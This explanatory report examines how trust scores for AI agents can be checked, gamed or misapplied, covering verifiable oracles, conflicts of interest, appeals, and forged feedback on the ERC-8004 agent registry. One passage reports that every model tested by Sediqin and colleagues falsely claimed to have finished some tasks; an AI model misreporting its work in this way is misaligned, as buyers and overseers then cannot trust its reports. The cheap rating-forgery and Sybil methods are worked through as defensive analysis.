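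Adding oracles can make a bad agent more likely to appear trustworthy if the operator chooses which results buyers see. If five independent oracles each pass a bad agent 10% of the time, the agent has a 41% chance of passing at least one, and the operator can show buyers only that result. Buyers should query oracles they have picked themselves rather than rely on the statement attached to the offer.

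### Recomputing the result

An oracle could instead publish its data and formula so that anyone can repeat the calculation. MolTrust, the company that criticised GoDaddy's scores because buyers can't check how they are calculated, has designed a system along these lines called the Combined Evidence Protocol. Kroehl, who describes the protocol, works for MolTrust, and the company sells the underlying trust service, so his claims need independent testing.

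The protocol is meant for a marketplace or consortium whose members distrust one another. It produces a yes or a no from five conditions about the relying parties that take part. These are the values planned for live use:

1. At least 31 days have passed since the thresholds went on public record, and no qualified participant has vetoed the result.
2. At least 101 relying parties pass the checks against Sybil identities.
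3. Those parties fall into at least four independent clusters.
4. No single party holds more than 10% of the voting weight.
5. No single cluster holds more than 33% of it.

The protocol infers clusters from endorsements because parties could easily lie about whether they are connected. It compares the accounts that endorse two parties and groups the parties together if the overlap exceeds 0.8. The overlap is measured by the Jaccard coefficient, usually defined as the number of endorsers the two have in common divided by the number who endorse either. Two parties with ten endorsers each, nine of them in common, have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, and count as one cluster.

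All five conditions must hold at once because a cheat could satisfy most of them individually. Suppose one person gets 98 accounts past the Sybil checks, and those accounts form one cluster while three honest parties each form their own. With equal voting weights, this group has enough members and enough clusters, and no member holds more than 10% of the weight. It fails only because one cluster holds 97% of the weight. If the cheat instead gave one account most of the weight, that account would exceed the individual cap. The waiting period gives outsiders time to spot a cleverer arrangement and object.

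With the planned values, the minimum of four clusters is redundant, because three clusters capped at 33% each could hold at most 99% of the weight. Clustering also looks easy to evade. If the two parties above shared eight endorsers instead of nine, their overlap would be 8/12, or 0.67, and they could count as independent. The veto is also a weak point, because a single hostile member who qualifies can block the result. Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested MolTrust's Sybil thresholds against a serious attack.

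To check a result, a sceptic downloads the data, compares it with a fingerprint stored on several blockchains, and runs the same short program. Everyone who does this gets the same answer, so nobody can just announce a result that suits them. Kroehl argues that this dissolves the oracle problem.

Recomputing a score removes the need to trust the oracle's arithmetic, but not its inputs. Suppose the reviewer accepted 30 of the translation agent's 50 contracts and the oracle recorded 46. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get 92% instead of the correct 60%. Kroehl compares his protocol to optimistic rollups, systems that process blockchain transactions in batches and let anyone recompute and challenge the outcome. But a rollup's inputs are transactions, which checkers can read for themselves, whereas somebody has to judge the quality of a translation and enter the result. In the Combined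 Evidence Protocol, the inputs include trust scores and Sybil checks from a registry that MolTrust runs, but no record of whom a marketplace admitted or turned away. A "yes" therefore shows broad participation but doesn't by itself show that the owner applied its admission rules fairly.

Recomputation is more useful when the oracle publishes the evidence behind the counts. If it released the 50 contracts, the translations and the reviewer's marks, a second reviewer could re-mark ten translations chosen at random. If the oracle had changed 16 rejections to acceptances, the second reviewer would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of the altered marks. Even this check wouldn't show that the translations came from the agent that ordinary customers get.

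So far the protocol has run only as a demonstration on a test network. Live use requires a registry of relying parties and links to several blockchains, which MolTrust has not yet finished. In the first phase, only checkers who sign a data-processing agreement will be able to rerun the calculation, so someone will still decide who can check it.

### Separating the measurer from the measured

False inputs are most likely when the party under test supplies them. Li and Xia address this in TaaS-Eval, a proposed procedure for testing systems that produce evidence about agents' actions. Testers must set the standard for correct answers before the run, and they may not derive it solely from the output of the system they are testing. Software testers call this standard an "oracle", which is a different sense of the word from "trust oracle".

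For the translation agent, the reviewer would write down in advance which errors make a translation unacceptable. The reviewer would not accept the agent's own report as proof that it had translated every clause, since every model Sediqin and colleagues tested falsely claimed to have finished some tasks.

One proposed test applies the rule to signed evidence. The testers have a compromised system sign a false report and keep an independent record of what really happened. The signature is valid, but a checker that accepts the report as grounds for action fails the test.

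TaaS-Eval also prevents some common ways of inflating a result. Testers set the number of repetitions and the rules for retries before they see any output, so they can't stop after a lucky run. Missing items count against the system. If it should produce 50 signed records and produces only 30, all of them good, its score is 60%. Four requirements are pass-or-fail, and a high average can't make up for failing one. Testers must record a disputed point as unresolved if they have no independent evidence about it.

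Li and Xia, who work for a China Mobile subsidiary, report no results, so nobody yet knows how well the procedure works or what it costs. A standard fixed in advance can still be bad. For example, a reviewer could follow the rule by deciding beforehand to ignore missing clauses.

theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*, whose author promotes a rival service called Agentcy Labs, proposes a stricter rule that whoever supplies the evidence on a question should not also deliver the verdict. The oracle in the running example breaks this rule because it chooses the test jobs, hires the reviewer and publishes the score. Splitting these roles among three organisations would be expensive for a $20 translator, but an outsider could at least appoint the reviewer.

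### Who pays for the verdict

An oracle that is formally separate from an operator may still want to please it if the operator pays. Suppose an oracle charges 1,000 operators $8,000 a year each, and would lose a tenth of them if buyers learned that it had knowingly passed a bad agent. Exposure would cost it $800,000 a year, while knowingly passing one more bad agent would earn it $8,000. In the first year, the dishonest pass is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 1%.

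Website privacy seals are a real case with similar fees. TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal that reassured their visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust. Edelman used safety ratings for about half a million of the most visited websites from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's downloadable programs on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

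| Group of sites | Untrustworthy | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 13,196 | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference persisted when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type of address. It was smaller but still statistically significant among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated test. He attributes the difference to adverse selection, because a seal that is easy to get attracts the sites that most need to look respectable. The untrustworthy share of all TRUSTe members grew from none of 28 sites in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But Edelman had no old safety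 ratings, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

BBBOnLine also charged its members, up to $7,000 a year, so payment by the certified party can't fully explain TRUSTe's worse result. BBBOnLine required members to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. BBBOnLine's better result is based on only three bad sites and is not statistically significant. Its stricter checks were also slow. It had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

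TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, that every successful applicant had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The last objection has some force because SiteAdvisor marked sites down for heavy emailing and adware, which the seal's rules did not restrict. Edelman's figures therefore show that the seal was a poor guide to things visitors cared about, but they don't show that its holders broke TRUSTe's rules. Less reassuringly, TRUSTe explained that one of the bad sites Edelman had named was on its public list through a database error and had never earned a seal.

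The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit, which would have misled anyone trying to judge its incentives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, or less than $200 per skipped review. Its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out most of its reviews.

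Credit rating agencies face the same conflict, with far more money involved. The company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it, and may go to another agency if it expects a better rating there. Critics blame this arrangement for some of the inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. That effect is hard to separate from honest mistakes about the housing market, so Edelman's comparison of sites with and without a seal is the more useful precedent for agent oracles. He suggests making certifiers liable for their worst errors, but notes that attempts to hold rating agencies and auditors liable have had mixed results.

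Charging buyers instead of operators would remove the oracle's incentive to please operators, but few buyers might pay, since one buyer can share a score with many others. Alternatively, a marketplace could charge every operator the same fee, whether its agent passes or fails, and assign the oracle at random, so that a lenient oracle would win no extra business.

### Scorers that sell the remedy

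A company that scores agents and also sells protection against them has a reason to score too harshly. SecureAuth (2026), an identity-security company, opened its free Agent Trust Registry to the public on 29 April and describes it as vendor-neutral. The registry gives widely used business agents a trust score and recommends safeguards for deploying them. SecureAuth's announcement of the registry also advertises Agentic Authority, the commercial platform behind it, which enforces such safeguards.

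SecureAuth's *Agent Trust Registry* (2026) lists 159 agents on its home page, according to an unofficial copy saved in May. The page marks Claude Code and OpenClaw "HIGH" and Salesforce Agentforce "MODERATE", with a note that high-risk agents need stronger security controls. It also invites visitors to book an assessment with SecureAuth.

SecureAuth's scores may still be accurate. The company says it does its own profiling rather than relying on developers' self-assessments, which should make the scores better evidence than a questionnaire. Outsiders could check them against the scores of an evaluator that sells no safeguards, and could test whether the method gives a rival's controls as much credit as SecureAuth's own. Adversa AI, another security company, has published every weight and rule behind *The AI risk quadrant for agents*, which covers 100 agents. It may have a similar conflict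 of interest, but outsiders can at least look for the effects in its rules.

SecureAuth's announcement offers security teams "an independent assessment before any agent is approved for enterprise use", but the disclaimer on the copied page states that the scores are not a recommendation or a certification, and that organisations should do their own evaluation. According to Edelman, TRUSTe's terms also prohibited visitors from relying on its seals. If an oracle's marketing encourages buyers to rely on it but its terms disclaim that reliance, buyers should assume that they will bear the loss when it is wrong.

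### Scoring without consent

Operators often have no say in whether somebody scores their agents. theCUBE Research compares the new agent registries to credit bureaus, and one of them belongs to the credit bureau Experian. This registry links verified consumers to the agents that act for them and continuously scores the agents' behaviour. theCUBE Research objects that operators can't inspect the scoring model or appeal against the result.

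Requiring the operator's consent before scoring an agent would usually be a mistake. Operators of bad agents would refuse, so buyers would see scores only for agents whose operators expected to do well. An oracle that orders 50 translations, pays for them and reports on their quality does only what any customer could do. Recording everything a shopping agent does is different, because the record also reveals what its owner buys. The scorer should need the owner's consent for that, whether or not the operator agrees.

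### When an oracle marks an agent down by mistake

The agent needs protection because a wrong score does damage quickly. Suppose the translation agent is as good as its tests suggest and earns $20 a minute, but the oracle mistakenly lowers its score to 0.78. Every buyer with a threshold of 0.80 leaves, and the operator loses $28,800 in sales a day, or $403,200 if the error takes two weeks to correct. The oracle loses nothing unless someone publicizes the mistake.

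Some registries can influence whether an agent reaches a shop at all. Network companies such as Fastly can check an agent against Experian's registry before its request reaches the shop's own software. If the agent is blocked, the shop may never learn that it lost a customer, so only the people behind the excluded agent have a reason to complain.

Riley (2026) argues in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* that filters will never catch all harmful software and that the alternative is to list what people can trust. He cites findings that 12% to 20% of the add-ons in repositories for OpenClaw (a popular personal agent) and similar software are malicious. These findings are a serious reason for caution, but under an approved list, an unassessed agent gets the same treatment as one that failed. Riley wants public, transparent and accountable institutions to do this work. He heads the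 Data Transfer Initiative, which already runs a trust registry for services that handle personal data.

To treat operators fairly, the oracle would first need to notify them of changes to their agents' scores. It would need a working contact for every operator, and would send the old score, the new score and the time the change takes effect. It could usually do this a few days ahead. If a thief had stolen the agent's key, the oracle should send the notice at the same moment as the downgrade, because an early warning would help the thief.

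The notice should give reasons specific enough for the operator to check or dispute. "Behaviour score lowered" is too vague. If the oracle reports that version 1.5.0 left out a clause in three of ten contracts on 9 November, the operator can rerun those contracts or show that the oracle tested the wrong version. The reasons should also specify the agent's settings, because Adversa AI finds that the same agent routinely scores several points differently when a customer configures it than when its developer ships it.

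An appeal needs a decision-maker other than the original scorer, a deadline, and the power to order a correction. Li and Xia propose a format for challenges and decisions. A challenge identifies the disputed statement and gives the grounds, the evidence, the remedy sought and a deadline for the response. The decision records who made it and any further route of appeal, and both documents stay attached to the original statement. Buyers could then see that a score was in dispute and offer payment on delivery instead of leaving. But the format doesn't provide an impartial judge, or anyone to compensate an operator for two lost weeks.

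Appeals are also expensive. If an oracle covers 10,000 agents and receives appeals for 1% of them each month, repeating 50 test jobs at $20 each for every appeal would cost $100,000 a month, plus the reviewers' pay. A fee that the oracle refunds after a successful appeal would discourage hopeless appeals, but a small operator that had just lost its income might not be able to afford it.

An oracle might also run an appeal procedure that never changes anything. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints to TRUSTe about its members since January 2003. According to TRUSTe's own published reports, none had required a member to change its practices. TRUSTe disputed that it was lax and pointed to a company it had expelled after complaints. These were complaints from users, not appeals by operators, but an oracle should publish how many of each it receives and how it decides them.

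### Publishing the method

An operator that can repeat a calculation can contest it much more easily. With the formula, the weights and the marking standard, the operator could show, for example, that the oracle had counted one failure twice or applied a rule for patents to a contract.

From the same information, operators can learn the cheapest way to raise a score. If the published method reveals that every test contract is under five pages, an operator can use a good model for short documents and a cheap one for the rest. This kind of gaming is less of a problem when points are hard to earn without doing the job well. An operator that studies a demanding accuracy standard and then meets it on all documents has improved the agent.

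An oracle can therefore publish its rules and keep the next set of test jobs secret. Before testing, it publishes a hash of the jobs, which commits it to them without revealing them. Afterwards it releases the jobs and the marks, and writes new jobs for the next round. Anyone can then confirm that the oracle didn't swap the jobs after seeing the results, and the operator can dispute individual marks. An oracle that wanted a particular agent to fail could still commit to 50 unusually difficult contracts, so an appeal panel would need to compare them with the jobs the oracle gave other agents.

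## How forged feedback defeated a public reputation registry

Under ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard for agent registries, anyone can register an agent, almost anyone can rate it, and anyone can read the ratings and calculate a score from them. The standard has no central oracle, so operators aren't subject to a secret formula and no single scorer can be bribed, but nobody rejects false ratings either.

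### Three registries and no official score

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. The owner can replace this file at any time.

The Reputation Registry stores feedback. A client submits a record with the agent's number, a value from −10^38 to 10^38, and optional tags such as "quality" or "uptime". The client can also link to a file with further details, such as proof of payment, and can revoke the record. The contract rejects feedback only from the agent's owner or authorised operator, identified by blockchain address.

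In the drafts by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent's owner uses the Validation Registry to name a validator and supply a job's inputs and outputs. The validator responds with a number from 0 to 100. The owner could name a validator it secretly controls, so buyers would have to decide which validators to believe, as they do with reviewers.

The standard leaves everything else to others, including payments, penalties for dishonest validators, protection against Sybil identities and the formula for a score. The one calculation it provides is a function called getSummary, which returns the plain average of the records that match the reviewers and tags the caller selects.

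Earlier drafts restricted feedback more tightly. In the first, which De Rossi and colleagues published in August 2025, an agent authorised a client to rate it by accepting the client's task. A later draft kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The contracts now in use have neither restriction. The authorisation rule would have kept strangers from posting bad ratings, but it would also have let agents choose their own reviewers, and its designers admitted that it "only partially mitigates spam". The limit on scores would have blocked the cheapest way to distort the average score.

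### Registrations without services

Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and feedback recorded up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and on two blockchains with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. They found 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
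| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

The paper's abstract overstates what the researchers measured when it describes the agents in the second row as having "at least one live service endpoint". The researchers tried to retrieve each agent's registration file at the end of the period and checked whether it listed a service, but did not report how many services answered. A file can still list a service that closed months ago, so the share of working agents may be lower.

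They also counted a file as valid only if one field matched the standard's identifier exactly, which might have excluded working agents with slightly faulty files. But including faulty files that list a service raises the shares only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

Most of these empty registrations look mass-produced or abandoned, though an empty registration isn't necessarily dishonest, because an operator may be reserving a name for later. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a file. On BSC, more than half share a single template description of a trading agent. Even among the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no link to a file at the end of the period, so it is hard to see how a client could have found their services through the registry.

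### Values that do not share a scale

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for using the average rating as a trust signal. The ratings must be comparable, a few entries must not be able to change the average much, each record must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it yields.

The values aren't comparable, partly by design. The standard's examples include ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times in milliseconds and revenue in dollars, all stored in the same field. If an agent gets 95 for quality, 1 for being reachable (meaning yes) and 1,640 for revenue (about the average revenue entry on Base), its average "score" is 579.

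Selecting a single tag doesn't guarantee that the values share a scale. Among the 19 Ethereum records tagged "review", the middle half of the values runs from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers marked out of 5 and others out of 100. A 4 could therefore mean very good or terrible. Reviewers mostly use "reachable" as a yes-or-no tag, but one entered 65.

The researchers also compared the average scores of 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base and found almost no correlation (0.05). They conclude that reputation doesn't carry over from one chain to another. The scores don't carry over, but reviewers on the two chains rate different things on different scales, so the result doesn't show that the agents behaved differently.

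### Moving the average

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker wants to raise the average to a threshold τ. The existing ratings add up to *nm*. If the attacker adds one rating of *v*, the new average is (*nm* + *v*) / (*n* + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives

*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

For an agent with 10 ratings averaging 80 and a threshold of 90, *v* is 11 × 90 − 10 × 80, or 190. The contract accepts this value. A longer record does not protect an agent, because the attacker only has to enter a more extreme number. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

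An obvious defence is to cap every rating at 100. The attacker then needs several ratings instead of one. If *k* is the number of forged ratings and *c* is the cap, the new average is (*nm* + *kc*) / (*n* + *k*), which reaches τ when

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (*c* − τ)

In the example, *k* is 10 × 10 / 10, or 10. The agent ends up with ten honest ratings averaging 80 and ten forged ratings of 100, for an average of 90.

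With a cap, a long record does help, since an agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 80 would need 1,000 forged ones to reach 90. But few agents have long records. Rated agents average 2.0 records on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that one rating of 100 was enough for the median agent on every chain to reach a threshold of 90, and that five or fewer were enough for 68% to 88% of agents.

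Sabotage is even easier when the threshold is high. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 95, a single zero lowers its average to 86, so a competitor could push it below a threshold of 90 even if the registry accepted only values from 0 to 100.

### Ratings without evidence

The contract doesn't check whether the reviewer has ever dealt with the agent. A reviewer may attach proof of payment or a task identifier, but 98.7% of records on Ethereum, 100.0% on BSC and 99.3% on Base have neither.

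Honest clients might not bother to attach proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked the payment histories of reviewers on Base. Only 6.2% had ever made a payment in the form that x402 uses, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The researchers call this a conservative estimate, because a reviewer who has paid one agent may have rated another. Almost no feedback has evidence behind it, but that doesn't prove that almost all of it is invented, because a client may have paid from a different address, on a different chain or by ordinary transfer, or may have used a free service.

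### The price of a forged score

Submitting feedback costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. At the study's median fees, the two attacks on the agent with ten ratings cost:

| Attack | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating of 190, without a cap | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ten ratings of 100, with a cap | $0.55 | $0.042 | $0.027 |

The attacker also needs a wallet (a blockchain account) other than the owner's. One such wallet is enough because the contract doesn't limit how often a reviewer can rate the same agent. One reviewer on Base submitted 1,181 records about a single agent. If one buyer trusts a forged score and pays $20 in advance for a worthless translation, even the most expensive attack in the table costs less than 3% of that payment.

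Xiong and colleagues compare the fees with the x402 payments that agents on Base have received. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a forged record (about a quarter of a cent). This is a rough measure of what an attacker could gain, because it counts past payments instead of the extra sales that a false score would bring. The low median also suggests that there is little to steal from most agents' customers so far, but almost any successful fraud would cover the cost of a forgery.

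### Who wrote the feedback

Owners can easily evade the rule against rating their own agents by setting up a second wallet. But a new wallet normally needs some currency to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain permanently records which address sent it. Xiong and colleagues used these records to look for Sybil identities. They found the first address to fund each reviewer's wallet, traced that address's first funder where possible, and grouped reviewers whose trails led to the same origin. They also joined groups across chains when the same address appeared on more than one.

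| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

For agents that lost only part of their feedback, removing the flagged records typically lowered the score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 points on BSC and 0.2 on Base. The suspicious feedback seems to have inflated scores mainly on Ethereum, especially for agents with a declared service, whose scores fell by a median of 15.9 points after the removal. On BSC and Base, the suspicious feedback looks more like indiscriminate automation than a campaign to promote particular agents.

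These results depend on how well a shared first funder indicates common control. If two strangers buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new wallets, the exchange's wallet is the first funder of both, and the method would put them in the same group. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that are smart contracts, but exchanges commonly pay out withdrawals from ordinary accounts, and the paper never mentions identifying or removing exchange wallets. If all 618 reviewers on Ethereum were honest people who had each bought currency from one of five large exchanges, the method could flag them all.

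Applying the same method to wallets that have never left feedback could help measure this problem. If it flagged about 70% of those wallets, the 73.5% for reviewers would mean very little.

The study's payment data are another reason for caution. On Base, 669 feedback records include an x402 payment identifier, and 668 of these lead to a real payment into the same escrow service, which holds a client's money until the work is done. Only 57 of the 770 Base records with any proof of payment came from reviewers who were not flagged, so at least 611 of the 668 records with real payments came from flagged reviewers.

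Xiong and colleagues say the rate is high among records with proof of payment because reviewers can enter anything in that field. But that doesn't explain the records that match real payments. Some operators may have paid their own agents through the escrow service, or reviewers may have copied the identifiers of other people's payments. The method may also have flagged genuine customers, for instance because a marketplace had funded its users' wallets. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

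The reviewers' behavior is more convincing evidence than their shared funding. On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, or about three-quarters of all feedback on that chain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of these records and submitted 6,295 of the records in one 24-hour period. Independent customers of an exchange would not behave like that. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The headline figures exclude wallets funded by smart contracts, so they may omit some forged feedback.

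In the much smaller Ethereum example, nine wallets wrote 90 records about three agents. The 73.5% for that chain is therefore best treated as the share of reviewers who deserve a closer look. Automated feedback can also be honest. A monitoring company might use several wallets to post accurate reports of which agents are online, and the method would flag those wallets because they share a funder. Such reports could be useful, but they shouldn't count as the opinions of several independent customers.

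The average rating fails the four conditions regardless of how many identities are Sybils. Anyone can change it for a few cents, and almost none of the records behind it include evidence.

### The designers' reply

The designers warned that results from unfiltered reviewers are open to Sybil attacks, and they never presented the plain average as a trust signal. They expected others to build reputation systems for reviewers. Callers of getSummary must now supply a list of reviewers, and the documentation for *erc8004 0.4.0*, a programming library for the standard, repeats this requirement. CryptoSlate describes the standard as closer to a shared record of events than to an on-chain Yelp, and says different marketplaces, insurers and auditors can compute their own scores from that record.

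This reply is partly convincing. If a buyer selects ten reviewers it already trusts, a stranger's rating of 190 never enters the average, and neither attack works unless the attacker controls one of the ten. But the required list only has to be non-empty, so a developer can skip this selection by asking the registry for every address that has rated the agent and passing the whole list back, which produces the unfiltered average again.

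Xiong and colleagues argue that none of the intended defences works yet. Selecting reviewers requires knowing which ones are honest, and no shared source of that information exists. A method such as EigenTrust could provide it, but somebody would have to choose the first trusted members. Selecting feedback by tag doesn't guarantee that scores with the same tag use the same scale. They also argue that outside scoring services can't solve the problem because these services have to work with the same bad feedback.

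The last point goes a little too far, because a scoring service can discard bad feedback. The researchers mention Helixa, which ignores the on-chain average and computes its own score for agents on Base. The main problem is that little usable feedback would remain. Across the three chains, only 853 of about 155,000 records include a declared payment or task, and only 57 of those come from reviewers who weren't flagged. Even if every flag were wrong, those 853 records could cover at most 853 of the roughly 34,000 rated agents.

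Some services may use the average despite the warning. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, a published scheme for collecting trust signals, uses an agent's average ERC-8004 rating and its number of ratings. The scheme's example record has no field to show which reviewers are included, so a reader could not tell whether anyone had filtered the reviewers.

Selecting reviewers also reduces honest clients' privacy, because a scorer has to recognise them from one rating to the next. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, points out that anyone can link a client's repeated interactions and may be able to infer its trading patterns. A law firm, for example, might not want competitors to see how often it rates an agent that translates merger contracts.

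### Six repairs and their cost to newcomers

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard. They also advise against transferring scores between chains until each chain's scores are reliable, because transfers would spread forgeries from the weakest chain to the others.

A standard test of whether an agent is live would let search tools hide placeholders. An honest newcomer would lose little beyond some visibility during an outage. But the researchers suggest checking whether a valid registration file exists, and 79% of registrations on BSC would pass that test even though only 4% declare a service. A better test would send the service a request and check for a response.

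**Fixed units and ranges for tags** would make ratings comparable and rule out the rating of 190, but they wouldn't stop ten ratings of 100. They would put little burden on newcomers, though an agent offering a new kind of service might have to wait for a suitable tag. Nuwa Protocol's modified version of the contracts already limits ratings to between 0 and 100.

A registry could use an average that resists extreme values, such as the median, which is the middle value when the ratings are in order. If all ten honest ratings are 80, a single rating of a billion leaves the median at 80. Ten ratings of 100 would still raise it to 90, so the median is no better than a capped average against inflation in this case. It is much better against sabotage. If an agent has ten ratings of 95, a competitor needs ten zeros to pull the median below 90, but only one to do the same to an ordinary average.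 A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest, works until the forged ratings exceed that share.

Robust averages such as the median need a reasonable number of mostly honest ratings. The median of two ratings is just their average, and rated agents on Ethereum have only two ratings on average. If most ratings are forged, as they may be on BSC and Base, the forgers decide the median. Xiong and colleagues would therefore also limit each reviewer's influence and give more weight to scores from many reviewers who have evidence. That would disadvantage a newcomer with one satisfied customer, but not unfairly, since one customer is weak evidence.

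The protocol could require proof of a real interaction by accepting feedback only from clients who had paid the agent or completed a recorded task with it. An operator could get around a payment rule by hiring its own agent. If an escrow service kept 5% of each payment, ten sham jobs at $20 each would cost the operator $10 in fees, but ten at one cent each would cost half a cent. The rule would therefore need to account for payment size.

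Honest newcomers would lose ratings from free trials and customers who pay in other ways. In the public discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' standard, one developer describes companies whose payments go through a regulated custodian. The custodian signs both the payment and the feedback, so a company's history builds up under the custodian's key and stays there if the company switches custodians.

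Xiong and colleagues suggest checking that the payment went to the rated agent's registered wallet. That check would reject all 668 escrow payments, because the money went first to the escrow service and then to provider addresses that matched none of the registered wallets. They also offer a milder alternative, in which the contract marks whether each rating has evidence and reports separate totals. This looks like the better first step, because a new agent's unproven ratings would stay visible and a cautious buyer could ignore them.

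A registry could make greater influence cost reviewers more. It could require a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating, or it could weight ratings by how much each reviewer had paid. A deposit would discourage honest reviewers more than forgers, because a customer who has just bought a $20 translation gains nothing by locking up another $20 to praise it, while a forger expects a return. New agents would suffer most because they have the fewest customers, so the deposit would be another burden that newcomers bear because new names are cheap. Weighting by payment avoids the deposit, but CryptoSlate warns that it makes big spenders look trustworthy.

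The deposit could instead come from the agent. A two-person team in the same public discussion has built AgentBond, which runs on a test network. If an agent fails to deliver, AgentBond gives the agent's deposit to the client. It calculates reputation from completed jobs, disputes and lost deposits. The team claims that nobody can fake this record because every entry is a blockchain transaction, but an agent could still build a reputation from sham jobs recorded the same way.

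As a default defence against Sybil identities, the researchers propose limiting the influence of each funder or group, or requiring reviewers to have a deposit, proof of payment or a verified identity. A limit per funder would bring back the problem with exchanges, because customers who use the same exchange share a funder. If an agent has 40 honest customers, 30 of whom bought their currency on one exchange while the other ten have separate funders, counting each funder once would leave it with only 11 reviewers. A forger could avoid the limit by using several exchanges. Verified identities would be harder to fake, but they cost money to check and would further reduce reviewers' privacy.

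The first three repairs are easy enough to adopt soon, but they stop only the crudest attacks. The other three could make forgery expensive, though much of the burden would fall on honest agents with few customers. Competing scoring services could try different versions before the standard makes one mandatory.

### What has changed since the study

Xiong and colleagues disclosed their main findings to the team behind ERC-8004 and revised their paper in response to the team's comments. Their October version still presents its recommendations as changes for a future revision of the standard, and no revision that adopts them has been found. Zhang and colleagues, also writing in October, still call ERC-8004 a proposed standard and respond to the same findings by limiting buyers' losses.

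The Validation Registry hasn't advanced much either. In April, Yulin Liu's *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out because there was too little on-chain data to describe. That same month, the instructions in *erc 8004 contracts*, a copy of the reference code, included a warning that this part of the standard was "still under active update" and would change later in the year. By June, developers on the forum where De Rossi and colleagues discuss the standard had proposed an extension for coordinating several validators, and others had suggested additions that would record who authorised an agent and within what limits. No finished revision has turned up.

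One example of what validation could add is AgentChain, a project that has connected its system for checking computations to the Validation Registry's interface on a test network. The worker locks up a deposit and submits a result, and anyone then has at least 24 hours to challenge it. If somebody does, the two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement to a smaller part of the computation. About 11 rounds reduce four billion steps to one. The system then checks that step directly, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

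Such a record would be much harder to forge than a rating, because a false result could cost the worker money. But a day is a long wait for a $20 translation, and the check, like any proof of computation, would not cover the quality of the work.

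## Why a good record may not predict the next action

The translation agent's profile can mislead a buyer even if every entry in it is true. This can happen even when the ratings come from real customers, the oracle is honest and competent, its tests are recent, and the operator hasn't changed the version since. There are several reasons for this, and more testing helps with only some of them.

### Failures too rare to appear

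A record without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails on any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a buyer can reasonably rule out every *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

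Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it for *n* above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed that keyhole operations had no deaths or complications because none had occurred in their own patients.

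| Tasks without a failure | Failure rates still plausible | Cost at $20 a task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Up to about 6% | $1,000 |
| 300 | Up to about 1% | $6,000 |
| 3,000 | Up to about 1 in 1,000 | $60,000 |
| 30,000 | Up to about 1 in 10,000 | $600,000 |

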